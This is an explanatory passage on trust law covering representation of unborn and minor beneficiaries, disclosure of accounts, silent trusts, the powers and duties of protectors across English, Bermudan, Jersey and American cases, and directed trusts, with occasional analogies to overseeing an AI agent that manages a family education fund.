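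For a particular question, such as whether to settle a claim, the trustee looks for an adult whose interest matches the child's, checks that the two don't conflict, and sends that adult the papers. Notice to the adult counts as notice to the child. If the adult consents, the child cannot object later, and no judge has to approve the agreement. Competent adults can still object for themselves before a consent takes effect. The comments cite *Barber v Barber* (1992), in which an Alaska court held that refusing to hear an adult beneficiary's objection had violated due process.

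Suppose the grandmother also created a second trust, which a bank will divide in 2045. Half will go to her daughter Elena, who has no children yet, and half to whatever children Elena has by then. The bank made an unauthorised investment that lost $90,000, and it offers to repay $60,000 if the beneficiaries drop the rest of the claim. Accepting would give up $30,000, while suing might recover the whole $90,000 or nothing. Elena would bear half of either outcome and her children the other half, so whatever choice is sensible for her is sensible for them. If she signs, a child born in 2031 cannot reopen the matter as an adult.

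Suppose instead that Elena was the trustee who made the investment. By settling for $60,000, she keeps $30,000 that she might otherwise have to repay. She loses $15,000 as a beneficiary and her children lose the other $15,000, so she comes out $15,000 ahead. The drafters' comments list a parent who is also the trustee as a typical conflict of interest. Elena's signature would not bind her children, and a court could appoint someone else to decide for them.

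A person may be a suitable representative on one question but not on another. According to the comments, people who are first in line to inherit from a trust may be able to approve a trustee's report on behalf of those who would inherit in their place, but not to consent for them to ending the trust. When the education fund's eldest grandchild turns eighteen, he could probably approve a report on investment fees on behalf of his younger cousins, since high fees hurt them all, but he could not consent for them to the fund paying for his film degree. A friendship or business relationship with the trustee could also disqualify him.

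The rules are less strict about how well the representative does the job. The comments refer to a guide to American property law, the *Restatement of Property* (1936), under which representation is good enough unless the representative was hostile to the person represented. Laziness or lack of skill matters only if it is evidence of hostility. By that standard, a mother who signs a document without reading it has probably bound her child. The code's drafters omitted any express requirement that representation be adequate and left the matter to the courts.

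Arent Fox's *Virtual Representation Statues Chart* (2022) shows that states differ in how they protect beneficiaries who are represented by someone else. Alabama, Arizona and Arkansas had an exception for conflicts of interest but no test of adequacy, and Alaska did the reverse. A child needs both protections, because the relative representing the child may be careless or may put her own interests first.

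Checking for conflicts on each question would also be useful for AI agents, because it is simpler to have one person approve everything an agent does on an account. When an agent spends a father's money, his daughter's approval is good evidence that the gas bill is correct, but very weak evidence that the agent should pay her $2,000 for "care expenses". The present owners in an apartment block can speak for future owners about whether a cleaning contract is overpriced, but not about whether to put off replacing the roof.

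### When a judge consents for the unborn

English law is more cautious about letting families change who gets what. In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), trustees asked the courts to approve a rearrangement of family trusts that would have saved estate duty, a tax on death. Some beneficiaries were children and others might not yet have been born, so they could not consent. The House of Lords refused. A later Bermuda judgment, *In the matter of an Application for Information about a Trust* (Evans, 2014), notes that the Lords strongly rejected the idea that courts could rewrite a trust and "alter beneficial interests to any extent".

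Parliament responded with the Variation of Trusts Act 1958. Adults who together own the whole interest in a trust could already agree to rearrange it. The Act lets a court consent on behalf of children, adults who lack capacity, the unborn, and some people who can't yet be identified, such as a beneficiary's future spouse. Except for one kind of trust, the judge must find that the change benefits each person for whom the court consents. The court cannot consent for a competent adult who refuses.

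In practice, the family's lawyers draft the new terms, the adults agree to them, and a family member applies to the High Court. Lawyers for the children normally give the judge a written opinion on whether the children would benefit. The judge then decides whether to consent on the children's behalf.

Benefit can include more than money. The trust in *Re Remnant's Settlement Trusts* (1970) was for the children of two sisters, but a child who was a practising Roman Catholic, or married to one, would lose their share to their cousins. One sister's children were Protestant and the other's were Catholic. The judge approved removing this condition, even though the Protestant children lost a good chance of a larger share. He thought they would gain more from family peace and the freedom to marry whomever they liked.

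In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1969), a father who had recently moved his family to Jersey wanted to move two trusts there too, which would have saved a lot of capital gains tax. The Court of Appeal refused to consent on behalf of the children and the unborn. Lord Denning thought that growing up in England was worth more to the children than the tax saving, and he doubted that the family would stay in Jersey.

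One can disagree with Denning about Jersey, and a family cannot reliably predict what a judge will consider good for its children. But relatives often stand to gain from the decision, and the judge does not. The main drawback is the cost of going to court. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (Briggs, 2008), an English judge wrote that the old assumption that trustees could always get a court's directions cheaply was "simply wrong in modern times".

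### The right to see the accounts

A representative who cannot see the accounts can do little more than take the trustee's word. Judges used to explain a beneficiary's right to see trust documents as a right of ownership. In *O'Rourke v Darbishire* (1920), a Law Lord said the documents were "in this sense his own". That explanation doesn't work well for a discretionary trust, in which the trustee chooses who receives money and a beneficiary may own nothing until chosen.

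*Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (Walker, 2003) shows how a trustee can keep a claimant uninformed. Vitali Schmidt, a senior executive at the Russian oil company Lukoil, died unexpectedly in 1997, and his nineteen-year-old son Vadim tried to trace his assets. Two Isle of Man trusts had received more than $105 million, but the settlor named in the documents was a company acting as a front. Vadim received about $14.6 million on behalf of his father's estate and believed much more was due. Some of the documents he obtained had passages blotted out, and the trustee resisted when he asked for full accounts.

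The Privy Council allowed Vadim's appeal. As Briggs explains, it held that access to trust documents depends on the court's power to supervise trusts, and that owning an interest in the trust is "neither sufficient nor necessary". Someone who merely hopes that a trustee will choose him can therefore ask for the accounts. But no beneficiary is entitled to any document. The court may refuse a remote beneficiary, release only some documents, or restrict what the applicant does with them.

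This is fairer to people like Vadim, but it makes the outcome harder to predict. An adult may pay a lawyer to find out what a judge will allow, but the parents of a three-year-old probably won't unless they already suspect something is wrong.

English trustees can also usually keep their reasons private. In *Re Londonderry's Settlement* (1965), the Court of Appeal held that trustees need not disclose their deliberations about which beneficiaries to pay, partly because disclosure could embitter the family. If the education fund's AI agent refuses to pay for a term abroad and saves its reasons, the trust company might argue that this rule covers the record. An overseer would therefore need a separate right to see it.

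American law relies more on trustees informing beneficiaries without being asked. Under section 813 of the Uniform Trust Code, a trustee must give the main beneficiaries its name and contact details within 60 days of taking office. Within 60 days of a trust becoming irrevocable, the trustee must tell them that it exists and that they can ask for a copy of its terms. Each year the trustee must send those who may receive money a report on the trust's property, income and payments, including the trustee's own pay. It must also notify the main beneficiaries before changing its fees, and may have to notify them before selling unusual assets that are hard to value or replace, such as a family business.

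The annual report can be informal. The drafters' comments suggest that tax returns and monthly brokerage statements might be enough if they are complete and clear. The report must give beneficiaries what they need to protect their interests, which several hundred raw log entries from an AI agent would probably not do. Sending the report to a parent normally counts as sending it to the youngest grandchildren.

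### A protector who refused to share the accounts

The Bermuda judgment of 2014 concerned a trust worth about $1 billion. One beneficiary had a potential 35 percent share. The person with the other 65 percent was also the protector, and the trust deed barred the trustees from giving anyone information without his written consent. The protector could demand any information he wanted, owed no fiduciary duty, and was liable only for fraud or dishonesty.

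The 35 percent beneficiary first asked for documents in October 2009. Almost two years later, after some inconclusive correspondence, the trustees' lawyers replied that the trustees could release nothing unless the protector agreed. The beneficiary's lawyers could not check this because they had no copy of the deed. The protector would release the deed on certain conditions, but none of the other documents. The beneficiary sued in December 2011.

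The protector's lawyer argued that someone with 65 percent of the fund could be expected to watch the trustees closely, which would protect the other 35 percent. This resembles the reasoning behind virtual representation, and it works for losses that everyone shares in proportion. It fails if the trustees favour the larger holder at the smaller one's expense, and the protector would then have a good reason to keep the accounts private.

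The court ordered disclosure, subject to a confidentiality agreement. It did not strike out the clause, but Evans held that the protector had to use the veto in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries, even though the deed said he owed no fiduciary duties. He could refuse only if a protector with no share in the fund would have had good reason to. The arrangement had "broken down" because his refusal apparently had nothing to do with running the trust properly. Evans drew on the "irreducible core" of duties from *Armitage v Nurse*, and on several textbooks, to conclude that a settlor cannot remove the court's power to supervise.

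The protector and the trustees also argued that the court should not intervene unless there was real cause for concern about how the trustees were running the trust. Evans rejected this as a fixed requirement. That seems right, since a beneficiary who has seen no accounts would struggle to show that anything was wrong with them. The trustees' lawyer, who backed the requirement, had told the court that he was there partly to protect, if necessary, three absent beneficiaries who were relatives of the man asking for the accounts.

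The Privy Council discussed the case twelve years later in *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026). It noted that the protector's consent did not relieve the trustees of the duty to decide for themselves whether to release information. It also quoted Evans's view that a protector "is bound by the same constraints as are the trustees". A settlor can therefore require a protector's consent before information is released, but the protector may not simply deny beneficiaries access to it.

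### Silent trusts and their stand-ins

The man in Bermuda at least knew that there was a trust. A beneficiary of a silent trust keeps her rights, unlike the beneficiaries of a STAR trust, who lose the right to enforce it. But she may never ask for the accounts, because nobody has told her that the trust exists.

The Uniform Trust Code, as first published in 2000 and amended the next year, let a settlor tell the trustee not to notify beneficiaries under twenty-five. If one of them found out anyway and asked questions, the trustee had to answer. Once the education fund's eldest grandchild turns eighteen, his parents can no longer represent him as a minor, but the trust company could wait seven more years to notify him.

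Utah Code's *Duty to inform and report* (2025) lets a trust's terms override the trustee's duties to keep beneficiaries informed and to answer their questions. Ohio Revised Code's *Trustee powers, duties, and relations* lets a settlor stop the trustee from telling current beneficiaries aged twenty-five or over about the trust, or from answering questions from current beneficiaries of any age, only if the settlor names a "beneficiary surrogate". The surrogate, who cannot be the trustee, receives the notices and reports and must act in good faith to protect the beneficiaries. If the surrogate stops serving and no successor takes over, the trustee again owes the beneficiaries its ordinary duties.

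This last rule is good because it gives a trustee who wants to keep the beneficiary uninformed a reason to keep a surrogate in place. But the Ohio section does not expressly give the surrogate power to sue, so a surrogate who spots a problem might have to tell the beneficiary, which the settlor wanted to avoid.

Delaware law is clearer about who can go to court for an uninformed beneficiary. Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* allow a beneficiary to be kept uninformed for a period, which may depend on her age, the settlor's lifetime, a fixed date or an event that is certain to happen. During that period, any "designated representative" then serving can go to court for her and make agreements that bind her, unless the trust's terms say otherwise. But the section doesn't require a trust to have a representative to keep a beneficiary uninformed. The code also distinguishes between representatives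 who are fiduciaries and those who aren't, so a beneficiary could depend on someone who owes her no duty of loyalty.

A designated representative's power to bind a beneficiary can harm her. Suppose the trust company overcharges the education fund in 2031, when one granddaughter is nineteen and doesn't know the fund exists. The company sends her representative, an uncle, a report that reveals the charge. In Delaware, his receipt of the report can count as hers for the time limit on bringing a claim. If he files the report away unread, the time limit may run out before she learns of the fund at twenty-five.

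Settlors have understandable reasons for keeping young beneficiaries uninformed. Many worry about schoolwork, as the grandmother might, and fear that a young heir will attract people who want to spend the money. The code's drafters were responding to parents and grandparents who wanted young people to become self-sufficient before learning about the money. Briggs, writing about the confidential letters in which settlors tell trustees their wishes, accepts that expecting money can harm young beneficiaries and that secrecy can keep a family on good terms. A stand-in with business experience may also understand the accounts better than a teenager would.

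But Briggs also points out that beneficiaries who know their prospects can plan their own lives and their children's education. Silence would be particularly odd for the education fund, since a granddaughter who has never heard of it might take out a loan or turn down a university place that the fund would have paid for. The trust company would also face no questions from the people with the most reason to ask them, for as long as the settlor chose. Silence does not reduce a trustee's other legal duties, as the drafters' comments say, but a beneficiary who doesn't know that the trustee exists is less likely to enforce them.

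Not telling a young beneficiary about a trust for a fixed period seems defensible if a stand-in has the power to sue, as in Delaware, and the secrecy ends when no stand-in is serving, as in Ohio. Once she learns of the trust, she should also get time to challenge past accounts, regardless of what her stand-in received. Permanent secrecy is much harder to justify, because fears about how a teenager will behave are little reason to keep a forty-year-old uninformed.

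Court cases cannot show how often stand-ins represent beneficiaries well. A dispute usually reaches a judge because somebody noticed a problem, and if a stand-in neglects an unborn or uninformed beneficiary, there may be nobody to notice. The drafters' comments on representation include reasons and examples but no figures on results. To get those figures, someone would have to audit a random sample of trusts, including ones nobody has complained about, and count the errors the stand-ins missed.

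## Should an overseer with a veto check only legality, or judge the merits?

The Bermuda protector who withheld the accounts had a veto over what beneficiaries could see. Many protectors can also veto bigger decisions, such as paying out a trust's capital or selling shares in the family company. Trust deeds usually list the decisions that need a protector's consent, but don't explain how the protector should decide whether to give it.

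Suppose the education fund's trust company, on its AI agent's recommendation, proposes to spend $300,000 on the eldest grandchild's film degree. The deed requires the consent of a protector, the children's aunt. The payment is within the company's powers and a sensible trustee could approve it, but the aunt thinks it would leave too little for the younger children. On the narrow view of her role, she only checks that the company is acting lawfully and rationally, so she has to consent. On the wider view, she can refuse if she thinks the payment is a mistake. In March 2026 the Privy Council decided that a protector who is a fiduciary has the wider role unless the trust deed restricts it.

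### Why offshore trusts have protectors

A family that sets up a trust in its own country can usually find trustees who know the family, such as an uncle or the family solicitor, but in Bermuda or Jersey it normally has to use a local trust company whose staff have never met the children. As Briggs and Richards explain, this is why settlors find protectors attractive, and protectors have been common in offshore trusts since the mid to late 1980s. A protector may be the settlor, a friend or a professional firm. Besides restraining the trustee, a protector can pass on the family's news and wishes. The Privy Council's *Press Summary of A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (2026) calls this role a "communications bridge".

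Protectors can often veto payments of capital. Trust deeds may also let them veto investment decisions, replace the trustee, add or exclude beneficiaries, control the release of information, or change which country's law governs the trust. But "protector", unlike "trustee", has no fixed legal meaning, so a protector has only the powers the deed gives.

A protector's main power is to stop a decision before it takes effect, while an enforcer can sue over a past breach. The two offices can overlap, but a protector may have no general right to sue. In *Davidson v Seelig* (2016), an English judge provisionally accepted that protectors with such powers could go to court only about the exercise of their own powers.

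### What a judge checks before approving a trustee's decision

The narrow view treats a protector like a judge whom a trustee has asked for advance approval, which lawyers call a blessing. Macfarlanes' *Cator v Thynn* describes an application by the trustees of three family trusts of the Longleat Estate, who wanted to use a power to benefit the Marquess of Bath.

*From Bishops To Blessings* traces the modern procedure to an unreported decision in 1995 by Robert Walker, who later wrote the judgment in *Schmidt v Rosewood*. Another judge adopted his scheme in *Public Trustee v Cooper*, reported in 2001, and according to Mourant's *Trustee decision making and the role of the court*, offshore courts have applied it too. Walker distinguished four kinds of case. Trustees may ask whether they have a power at all. They may ask the court to bless a momentous decision they have made but not yet carried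 out. They may surrender the decision to the judge, who then makes it. Or someone may challenge what the trustees have already done.

Most of the argument about protectors concerns blessings. The judge applies much the same test that Justice Kawaley applied to the Cayman enforcer in *AA v JTC*. The trustees must have considered the right things and reached a decision that reasonable, properly informed trustees could have reached. If reasonable trustees could spend anything from $100,000 to $300,000 on the film degree, the judge will approve $300,000 even if he would have chosen $100,000 himself. Judges defer to the trustee because the settlor chose the trustee, not the court, to make these decisions.

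### The dispute over the X Trusts

The case that reached the Privy Council, *A and 6 others v C and 13 others*, concerned trusts set up from the 1950s onwards by a businessman, whom the courts called Mr X, and his relatives. The trusts came to hold billions of pounds, including a large stake in a company he had founded. In 1989 and 1990, Bermudian companies replaced the English trustees of many of these trusts. The family barely knew the new trustees, so its advisers arranged "Operation Protector", which had made two Jersey companies protectors by the mid-1990s. The trustees needed the protectors' written consent to pay out capital, sell the company shares or vote them.

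In 2017 the trustees proposed dividing the fortune. Their starting point was two-thirds for the family of Mr X's son and one-third for the family of his daughter. The daughter's family opposed the plan, and the protectors said they were unlikely to consent.

The protectors had three objections. It was unclear whether the trustees could later revoke the division. The company shares might lose value unless the two families agreed on how to vote them together and on offering them to each other before selling to outsiders. The protectors also thought the division was unfair.

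In October 2020, Kawaley, also sitting in Bermuda, approved the outline of the plan. He considered an unequal split rational, though he could see why the daughter's family thought it unjust. If the protectors had to apply the same test of rationality, they could still insist that the trustees consider the share price. But if the trustees did so and reasonably decided to go ahead, the protectors would have to consent, even if they thought a fairer division was possible. In January 2021 the trustees asked the court which role the protectors had.

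### The case for checking only legality

In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2021), Kawaley gave the protectors the narrow role. He accepted that the words "without the prior written consent", read literally, suggested a full veto. But the deeds gave the powers to the trustees, and he thought a lawyer who wanted the protectors to have an equal say would have said so more clearly.

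The Court of Appeal agreed. Gloster (2023), in *In the Matter of the X Trusts*, gives the fullest defence of the narrow role. She argues that a protector with the wider role would in effect make the trustees' decisions. Suppose the trustees want to pay capital to one beneficiary, and the protectors think another should receive some too. If the protectors refuse consent until the trustees agree, the first beneficiary meanwhile gets nothing, even though the trustees acted properly and the deed left the choice to them.

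In her other example, which is close to the education fund, trustees want to pay for a young woman's education. The settlor insists that university would be a waste of time for her and that she should receive no capital until she marries. She has behaved irresponsibly in the past, so the protectors could rationally refuse. But the trustees have considered all this and believe she now means to finish a degree. Gloster would have found it "very surprising" if the protectors could still stop the payment.

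The narrow role seems useful, because an overseer who checks legality before every large payment can prevent losses that a three-year-old's family would otherwise have to notice and then sue to recover. Critics say the role adds nothing, since a court can already check whether a trustee is acting rationally, but a court checks only when somebody applies to it, which may be after the money has gone. Brian Green, the lawyer for the son's family, called the protector's consent a "real-time brake". *Protectors Powers* (Cooper, 2021) notes that Kawaley accepted that this gave beneficiaries something cheaper and quicker than going to court.

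Kawaley also said that the narrow role did not stop protectors from suggesting alternatives, or from refusing consent if they felt strongly that a proposal was "seriously misconceived". This makes the role sound more useful but weakens the argument for it, because a protector can think a proposal seriously misconceived even when reasonable trustees could adopt it. If she may refuse consent in that case, she is judging the merits. Otherwise, the trustees can hear her alternatives and still insist on her consent.

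### How a Jersey court reached the opposite answer

About a month after Kawaley's ruling, Jersey's Royal Court published its decision in *In the Matter of the Piedmont Trust and Riviera Trust* (2021). Sir Michael Birt, a former head of Jersey's judiciary, learned of the Bermuda ruling only when he circulated his draft. He read it and kept to his own view.

In *Re Piedmont Trust and Riviera Trust* (2022), the trustees of two family trusts wanted to distribute everything, and the beneficiaries disagreed about their shares. The parties included a guardian ad litem and an advocate representing unborn descendants. The trustees made a proposal in November 2019, but the protector would not consent. In September 2020 the protector emailed them suggesting different distributions. The trustees reconsidered and made a new proposal, and the protector accepted it, although it was very different from what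 the protector had suggested. Some of the grandchildren argued that the protector should have consented to the first proposal if it was rational.

Birt rejected the narrow view. Settlors often appoint themselves or an old friend as protector, and he asked why they would "bother to go to the trouble" if they only wanted a check on rationality, which a lawyer would do better. He gave the example of a settlor who worries about grandchildren receiving too much money too young. If the trustees decide to pay a young grandchild a large sum, a court probably won't call the decision irrational. On the narrow view, the protector would be "helpless", however harmful she thought the payment would be.

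In both Birt's example and Gloster's, a protector wants to keep money from a young person whom the trustees are willing to trust. Most readers will probably side with the protector in the young grandchild's case and with the trustees in the student's. But a settlor cannot give a protector the power to stop only the payments that later turn out to be mistakes. The answer depends on whether a second opinion from someone who knows the family will prevent more harm than it causes, and neither judge had evidence about that.

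Gloster replied that knowledge of the family is useful in the narrow role too, because a protector can tell the trustees things they don't know and make sure the trustees consider them. This helps when the trustees lack information, but not when they have it and judge badly. The aunt can tell the trust company that her nephew has dropped out of two courses. If the company considers this and still approves the film degree, she has nothing more to contribute.

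### What the Privy Council decided

On 19 March 2026 the Privy Council unanimously reversed the Bermuda courts. Briggs and Richards asked what limits the deeds and the general law placed on the veto. They thought it was a mistake to assume that the settlor must have had one of two ready-made roles in mind. Someone whose consent is needed can normally refuse for any honest reason. If a tenant needs the landlord's consent to keep a pet, for example, the landlord doesn't have to be reasonable unless the lease or a statute requires it. The deeds of the X Trusts contained no such restriction. Professionals had drafted them carefully, so the judges treated any gap as deliberate.

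Other clauses supported this reading. The protectors could waive the need for their consent, either for one decision or permanently. Gloster had taken this as a sign that their role was fairly minor. Briggs and Richards thought it showed the opposite, because it would be "unusual to allow a watchdog or enforcer to stand down whenever it chooses". If the aunt's job is to give her opinion on what is good for the children, she may sensibly decide that the trust company no longer needs it. But it is hard to see why the grandmother would let her step down for good if her job is to stop the company breaking the law. Green suggested that protectors might waive consent when a decision was urgent or repeated an earlier one, which could explain a single waiver but not a permanent one.

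Under another clause, if there were two protectors and they disagreed, the trustees only had to consult them and could then go ahead. That is reasonable when protectors disagree about whether a payment is wise, but it would be odd if one of them were warning that the payment was illegal. Consent was also required only for decisions about capital and important shareholdings. A settlor who mainly feared unlawful conduct would probably have wanted protectors to check much more.

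The Privy Council interpreted these deeds convincingly, but it did not decide that overseers in general do better work when they judge the merits. Everyone in the case accepted that a settlor could choose the narrow role, the wider role or something else. A settlor who wants the narrow role should now say so in "clear and unequivocal terms", as Mondaq's *Consent as control* advises. The judges decided that the protectors could refuse a two-thirds to one-third split if they thought it unfair, but did not decide whether it was.

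### Deadlock and cost

The strongest practical objection to the wider role is that the trustees and the protector can deadlock. Under the narrow role, the trustees can ask a judge whether their proposal is rational, and if it is, the protector has to consent. Under the wider role, both sides may be acting properly even though they disagree. Green pointed out that the trust then stays as it is, even if neither side thinks that is best for the beneficiaries.

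Birt and the Privy Council both replied that a settlor who requires two people to agree must accept that sometimes they won't. Briggs and Richards added that trustees and protectors have a duty to look for common ground and that most will find it, but did not say what happens if the two sides fail. Birt had left open whether a court could step in when a deadlock was doing real damage. Green accepted that trustees could surrender their decision to a judge, who could then direct the protectors to consent, but he called this cumbersome. The lawyer for the daughter's family argued that even then a court should not normally override the protectors.

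Collas Crill's *In the representation of Summit Services* describes a Jersey dispute in which a protector refused to consent to dividing a trust. The court examined the refusal along with the trustee's decision, and gave the trustee its blessing. In an earlier Jersey case, from 2020, the court let a trustee pay out £50,000 without the protectors' consent. The protectors had not seen some confidential information about the payment, and the court was sure they would have agreed if they had. A court can also remove a protector. Mondaq's *Removal of a protector* reports a dispute in which Guernsey's Royal Court did so without choosing between the narrow and wider roles. These cases suggest that a veto need not block a trust permanently, but a family still has to pay for a court hearing to settle the matter.

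Gloster also worried that after the trustees consult the family, hire experts and reach a decision, the protector may do it all again. If the decision is how to vote at a shareholders' meeting, there may not be time. Briggs and Richards answered that a trustee can keep the protector informed as a proposal develops, and that nobody had produced evidence of how much the wider role costs in practice. Keeping the protector informed helps only if the protector cooperates, and the X Trusts' trustees said their protectors had previously declined to get involved early. The judges also noted that any extra cost would be small for these trusts, but a family with a $60,000 fund would notice it.

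Nearly nine years passed between the trustees' first proposals and the Privy Council's ruling. The protectors' refusal caused some of that delay, but litigation over their role took up more than five years. Another sentence in the deeds defining that role might have avoided the litigation.

### What a protector with the wider role may not do

A protector who is a fiduciary must be loyal to the beneficiaries. Briggs and Richards list three main limits. She may not profit from her position without permission. She may not act where her own interests conflict with her duty. And under the proper-purpose rule, she may use a power only for the reasons the settlor gave it to her. If the aunt refuses to approve the film degree until the trust company moves the fund's investments to her friend's firm, she breaks the proper-purpose rule, even if the friend is good at investing. Her veto exists to stop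 unwise payments, and she cannot use it to bargain over decisions that don't need her consent. A paid professional protector will probably also owe a duty of reasonable care and skill.

Green argued that the duty of loyalty ruled out the wider role. Trustees of a family trust can favour one beneficiary over another, but protectors owe their duty to the whole family, so he said they had no authority to judge such choices. The Privy Council disagreed, because a fiduciary's duties depend on the job she has taken on. The aunt may therefore approve a payment that helps only one grandchild, or refuse it because of its effect on the others.

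A protector also cannot dictate the trustee's decision. In *Piedmont*, Birt said that the trustee makes the decision and the protector only decides whether to consent to it. She may explain her concerns and suggest something else, as the protector in that case did by email, but she may not announce that she will accept only one particular result. She should often consent to a decision that she would have made differently. Gloster found it puzzling that a protector can refuse a rational proposal but should accept many that she considers second best, and neither Birt nor the Privy Council said precisely where the line is. A sensible rule would be for the aunt to ask whether the payment is good enough for the children, not whether it is the best use of the money, though close cases would still be open to argument.

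In another Jersey case, *In the Matter of the A and B Trusts* (2012), beneficiaries asked the court to remove a protector who saw himself as the "living guardian and enforcer of the settlor's wishes". The court held that he had misunderstood his job and that his main duty was to the beneficiaries. Trustees have to consider a settlor's wishes but don't have to follow them, and a protector can only try to make sure that the trustees consider them. This partly answers Gloster's example of the student. A protector could not refuse to pay for her degree simply because the settlor disapproved of it, but could refuse after honestly concluding that the money would do her more harm than good.

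To judge a proposal, a protector needs to know the reasons for it. Beneficiaries often have no right to see a trustee's reasons, but according to Bedell Cristin's *Jersey Court declines to follow Bermuda Court on the role of protectors* (2021), *Piedmont* entitles protectors to understand them before deciding whether to consent. If the trust company relies on an AI agent's recommendation, the aunt could ask what the agent took into account and why the company accepted its advice, and it would not be enough for the company to answer that the agent had rated the payment "suitable".

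### Which mistakes each kind of overseer misses

An overseer who checks only legality needs to understand the mandate and the law and to see a reliable record of what the agent or trustee considered, but she doesn't need to know the family. She can catch a payment to someone who isn't a beneficiary, a breach of a spending limit, or a decision that never considered the younger children. Because the test is the same each time, one specialist could check decisions for many families. But she has to let through any poor decision that a reasonable trustee might have made. If the education fund's agent recommends the most expensive acceptable course for each of the first three grandchildren, each payment might pass, but together they could leave little for a cousin born in 2035.

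Judging the merits takes more knowledge than checking legality. The aunt has to understand the children, what the fund can afford and what else the money could pay for. She still has to consider whether a payment is lawful because, as Gloster noted, the wider role includes the narrow one. She may know her nephew well but miss a tax rule or a limit in the deed, so she might need a lawyer's help.

She will also sometimes block good decisions. These mistakes are harder to notice than bad payments because the money is still in the fund, so she seems to have protected it. But a nephew can lose his university place because the fees were due in September and his aunt was still arguing with the trust company in October.

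The grandmother can give the aunt different roles for different payments. She could ask for only a legality check on ordinary school fees, where there is little to disagree about, and let the aunt judge the merits of any payment above $50,000. She should state these roles in the deed. If it just requires the aunt's consent and the aunt is a fiduciary, a court following the Privy Council will probably let the aunt judge the merits, even if the grandmother only wanted someone to check the rules.

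Either kind of veto works only on decisions that reach its holder. If the aunt's consent is needed only for large payments, she won't be asked about the agent's habit of picking investments that cost half a percentage point too much. She also can't veto something the agent never proposes, such as tutoring for a child who is falling behind and whose parents haven't thought to ask for it.

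## Must an overseer actively look for wrongdoing, and who checks the overseer?

American law mostly doesn't require an overseer to look for problems that nobody brings to her. In the best-known case, trustees for Robert McLean, a disabled man, spent much of his settlement money while a protector who had the power to dismiss them left them in place.

### The protector of the McLean trust

A car accident in 1996 left Robert McLean quadriplegic. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust U/A/D March 31, 1999 v. Ponder* (2013), his first lawyer, Patrick Davis, referred him to another, J. Michael Ponder, who obtained a large settlement. The money went into a trust designed to let McLean keep his government benefits, and Ponder became its protector. Ponder could remove trustees, appoint new ones and choose his own successor. Under the trust deed, he held this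 authority "in a fiduciary capacity" but was not liable for anything he did in good faith. The deed gave him no power to supervise the trustees or direct their work.

The original trustees resigned in May 1999, and Ponder replaced them with Davis, Davis's law firm and Daniel Rau. The new trustees had sent Ponder clients over the years, and he had shared some of the resulting fees with Davis and his firm. The later lawsuit alleged that in the summer of 2000 McLean and his attorney told Ponder that the trustees were misspending the money. Davis stayed until July 2001, when he and Ponder both resigned. Ponder had already chosen their replacements.

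McLean's mother, Linda, became a trustee in 2002. Two years later the trust sued Ponder and the others who had served as protector or successor trustee. The others settled. Ponder argued in his defence that he had no duty to supervise the trustees or remove them, according to IFC Review's *The Trust Protector in the US*.

The trial court agreed with him in 2005, but the Court of Appeals revived the case in *McLean v Davis* (2009). The appeals court had never considered what a protector's duties were. *Trust Protectors* (2009) explains that Missouri's statute didn't define them, so the court turned to the wording of the trust. The deed called Ponder a fiduciary, which gave him some kind of duty. The trial court had to decide what that duty was and to whom he owed it.

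In October 2011, six days before the scheduled trial, the trial court found that Ponder had "no obligation to monitor the activities of the Trustee", but it did not think a protector could "simply ignore" conduct that threatened the purposes of the trust.

The judge still ruled against the trust, ending the trial after hearing its evidence, and the Court of Appeals affirmed the ruling in 2013. According to Midpage's *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust* (2013), the trust lost mainly because it had not shown that Ponder's failure to act cost it any money. Ponder argued that the trustees had spent the money before he had notice of a problem, and that nobody had proved a prompt replacement would have prevented the losses.

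Suppose trustees waste $700,000 before anyone warns the protector and another $200,000 afterwards. If he has no duty to monitor them, he isn't responsible for the $700,000. He might have to repay some of the $200,000, but only if those suing for the trust can prove that new trustees would have stopped the spending in time. A duty that begins when the protector learns of a problem may begin after most of the money has gone. It also gives him a reason to avoid learning of problems, for example by not reading the bank statements.

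Ponder's position has some merit, because the deed did not ask him to supervise anyone, and few people would accept the job if a court could add that duty years later. A later Missouri law, in the *2021 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2021), makes a protector a fiduciary unless the trust provides otherwise, but leaves it to the trust to set out the protector's duties. A Missouri family that wants a protector to check the accounts should still put that in the deed.

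### How the Uniform Directed Trust Act divides responsibility

Other states had similar doubts. Marshall (2013), in *Trusts & Estates Law*, described a "fiduciary guessing game" in Arkansas. In 2017 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, approved the Uniform Directed Trust Act. Under the Act, a "trust director" is someone who has power over a trust but is not a trustee, whatever the deed calls them. A "directed trustee" is a trustee who must follow the director's decisions. Morley and Sitkoff (2018) explain the reasons for the main rules in *Making Directed Trusts Work*. They led the drafting, so they are hardly neutral, but they describe the alternatives fairly.

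Suppose the grandmother makes an uncle the director of the education fund's investments and leaves everything else to the trust company.

Section 8 gives the uncle the same duties of loyalty, care and impartiality that a trustee with his powers would have. Morley and Sitkoff think it self-evident that the person with a power should be responsible for how it is used. The deed can relax his duties only as far as it could relax a trustee's, so it cannot excuse bad faith or reckless indifference. But it can give a director a power that arises only when someone asks her to use it, in which case she has no duty to keep watching until she is asked.

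Delaware is more permissive and lets a deed provide that a director isn't a fiduciary at all. In 2017 a Delaware court dismissed a complaint against a director for that reason. Morley and Sitkoff point out the odd result that a trustee who carries out an order can have a stricter duty than the director who gave it.

Under Section 9, the trust company must take reasonable steps to carry out the uncle's instructions, and it isn't liable for doing so unless complying would be "willful misconduct" on its own part. If he tells it to buy a particular share, it must buy promptly and at a reasonable cost, but it doesn't have to consider whether the share is a sensible investment. It must refuse an instruction outside his powers. If it reasonably doubts what its duty is, it can ask a court.

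The Act leaves judges to define willful misconduct. Delaware's definition requires malice, or conduct meant to defraud someone or gain an unconscionable advantage. It excludes negligence, gross negligence and even recklessness.

Alaska, Nevada, New Hampshire and South Dakota had gone further, with laws under which a directed trustee has no duty at all when it follows instructions. Supporters of these laws argue that beneficiaries lose nothing, because the settlor could have made the director the only trustee. Morley and Sitkoff give the example of a director who orders the trustee to sell trust property to the director's spouse at a bargain price. If a court applied one of these laws literally, the trustee could sign the deed knowing that the director was breaking his duty, and would not be liable to the beneficiaries.

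The drafters rejected that model partly because trust law has traditionally held every trustee to some minimum duty. They also expected judges to find another way to hold such trustees liable, which would leave trustees less certain of their position. And directed trusts were popular in Delaware, which suggested that trust companies could accept the willful misconduct standard.

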